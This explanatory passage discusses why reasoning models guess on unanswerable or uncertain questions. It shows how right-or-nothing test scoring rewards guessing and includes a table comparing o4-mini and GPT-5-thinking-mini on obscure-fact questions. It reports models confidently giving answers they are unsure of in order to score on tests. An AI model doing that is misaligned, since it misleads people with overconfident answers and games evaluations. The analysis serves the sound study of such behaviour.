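One likely cause is that developers usually train and test reasoning on problems that have answers. Many tests also give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model gains by guessing even with only a 10% chance of being right. If a test instead deducted three points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, since the expected score from answering with probability p of being right is p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.75.

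Reasoning models don't have to guess so often. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its small reasoning models on questions about obscure facts.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave up very few right answers and avoided about two thirds of the errors. But these questions all had answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model would notice a missing detail. Both sets of results also come from models far weaker than those of late 2026. Penalties for wrong answers can teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but a model that doesn't notice the number of pens is missing may answer anyway, because its confidence will be high.
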